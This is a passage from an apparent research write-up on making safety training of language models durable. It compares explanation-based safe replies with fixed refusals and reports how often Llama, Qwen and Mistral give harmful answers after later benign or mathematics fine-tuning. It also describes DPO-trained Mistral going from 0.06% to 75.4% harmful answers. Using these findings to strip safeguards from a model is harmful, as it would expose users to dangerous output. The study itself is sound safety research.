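| Explanations (NEST) | 28.8% → 58.7% | 10.5% → 70.1% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

The explanations gave the lowest harmful shares at both stages for all three models. The evidence that their effect also lasts longer is less consistent. On Qwen, the harmful share rose by 30 percentage points with explanations and by 26 with fixed refusals, although a model that starts with more harmful answers has less room to get worse. On both Qwen and Mistral, it rose least with the chat model's usual replies. The effect of explanations did last longer on Llama, and also when the researchers continued training on mathematics problems, where the refusal rate fell from 67.7% to 34.2%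 with explanations and from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed refusal is a narrow habit with little connection to the request, so it is easy to learn and overwrite. In one test, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence. They also found that safety tended to decline more when the original model had assigned the safe replies a low probability. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each model's experiments, but only 0.28 when they pooled all the results. The explanations were also longer and more varied than the fixed refusals, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered most.

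Explaining why something is dangerous can reveal how it works. After training on explanations, 5.2% of Llama's answers contained highly specific harmful content, compared with 4.0% after training on fixed refusals. With a looser threshold, the rate was lower after training on explanations (20.8%) than on fixed refusals (23.5%).

The researchers also tried examples that place harmful text before the safe reply, following Qi and colleagues. With explanations as the safe replies, this raised Llama's harmful share immediately after safety training from 35.1% to 63.8%. The researchers suggest that the harmful text in the examples taught the models to produce it. Qi and colleagues started with a chat model that already refused reliably, which may explain why their version worked much better.

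DPO produced the clearest example of suppression without removal. After safety training on ordinary preference pairs, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 0.06% of the AdvBench requests, but fine-tuning it on harmless instructions then raised the rate to 75.4%. Choosing pairs that favoured natural, helpful safe replies made little difference, as the rate still rose from 0.19% to 71.3%.
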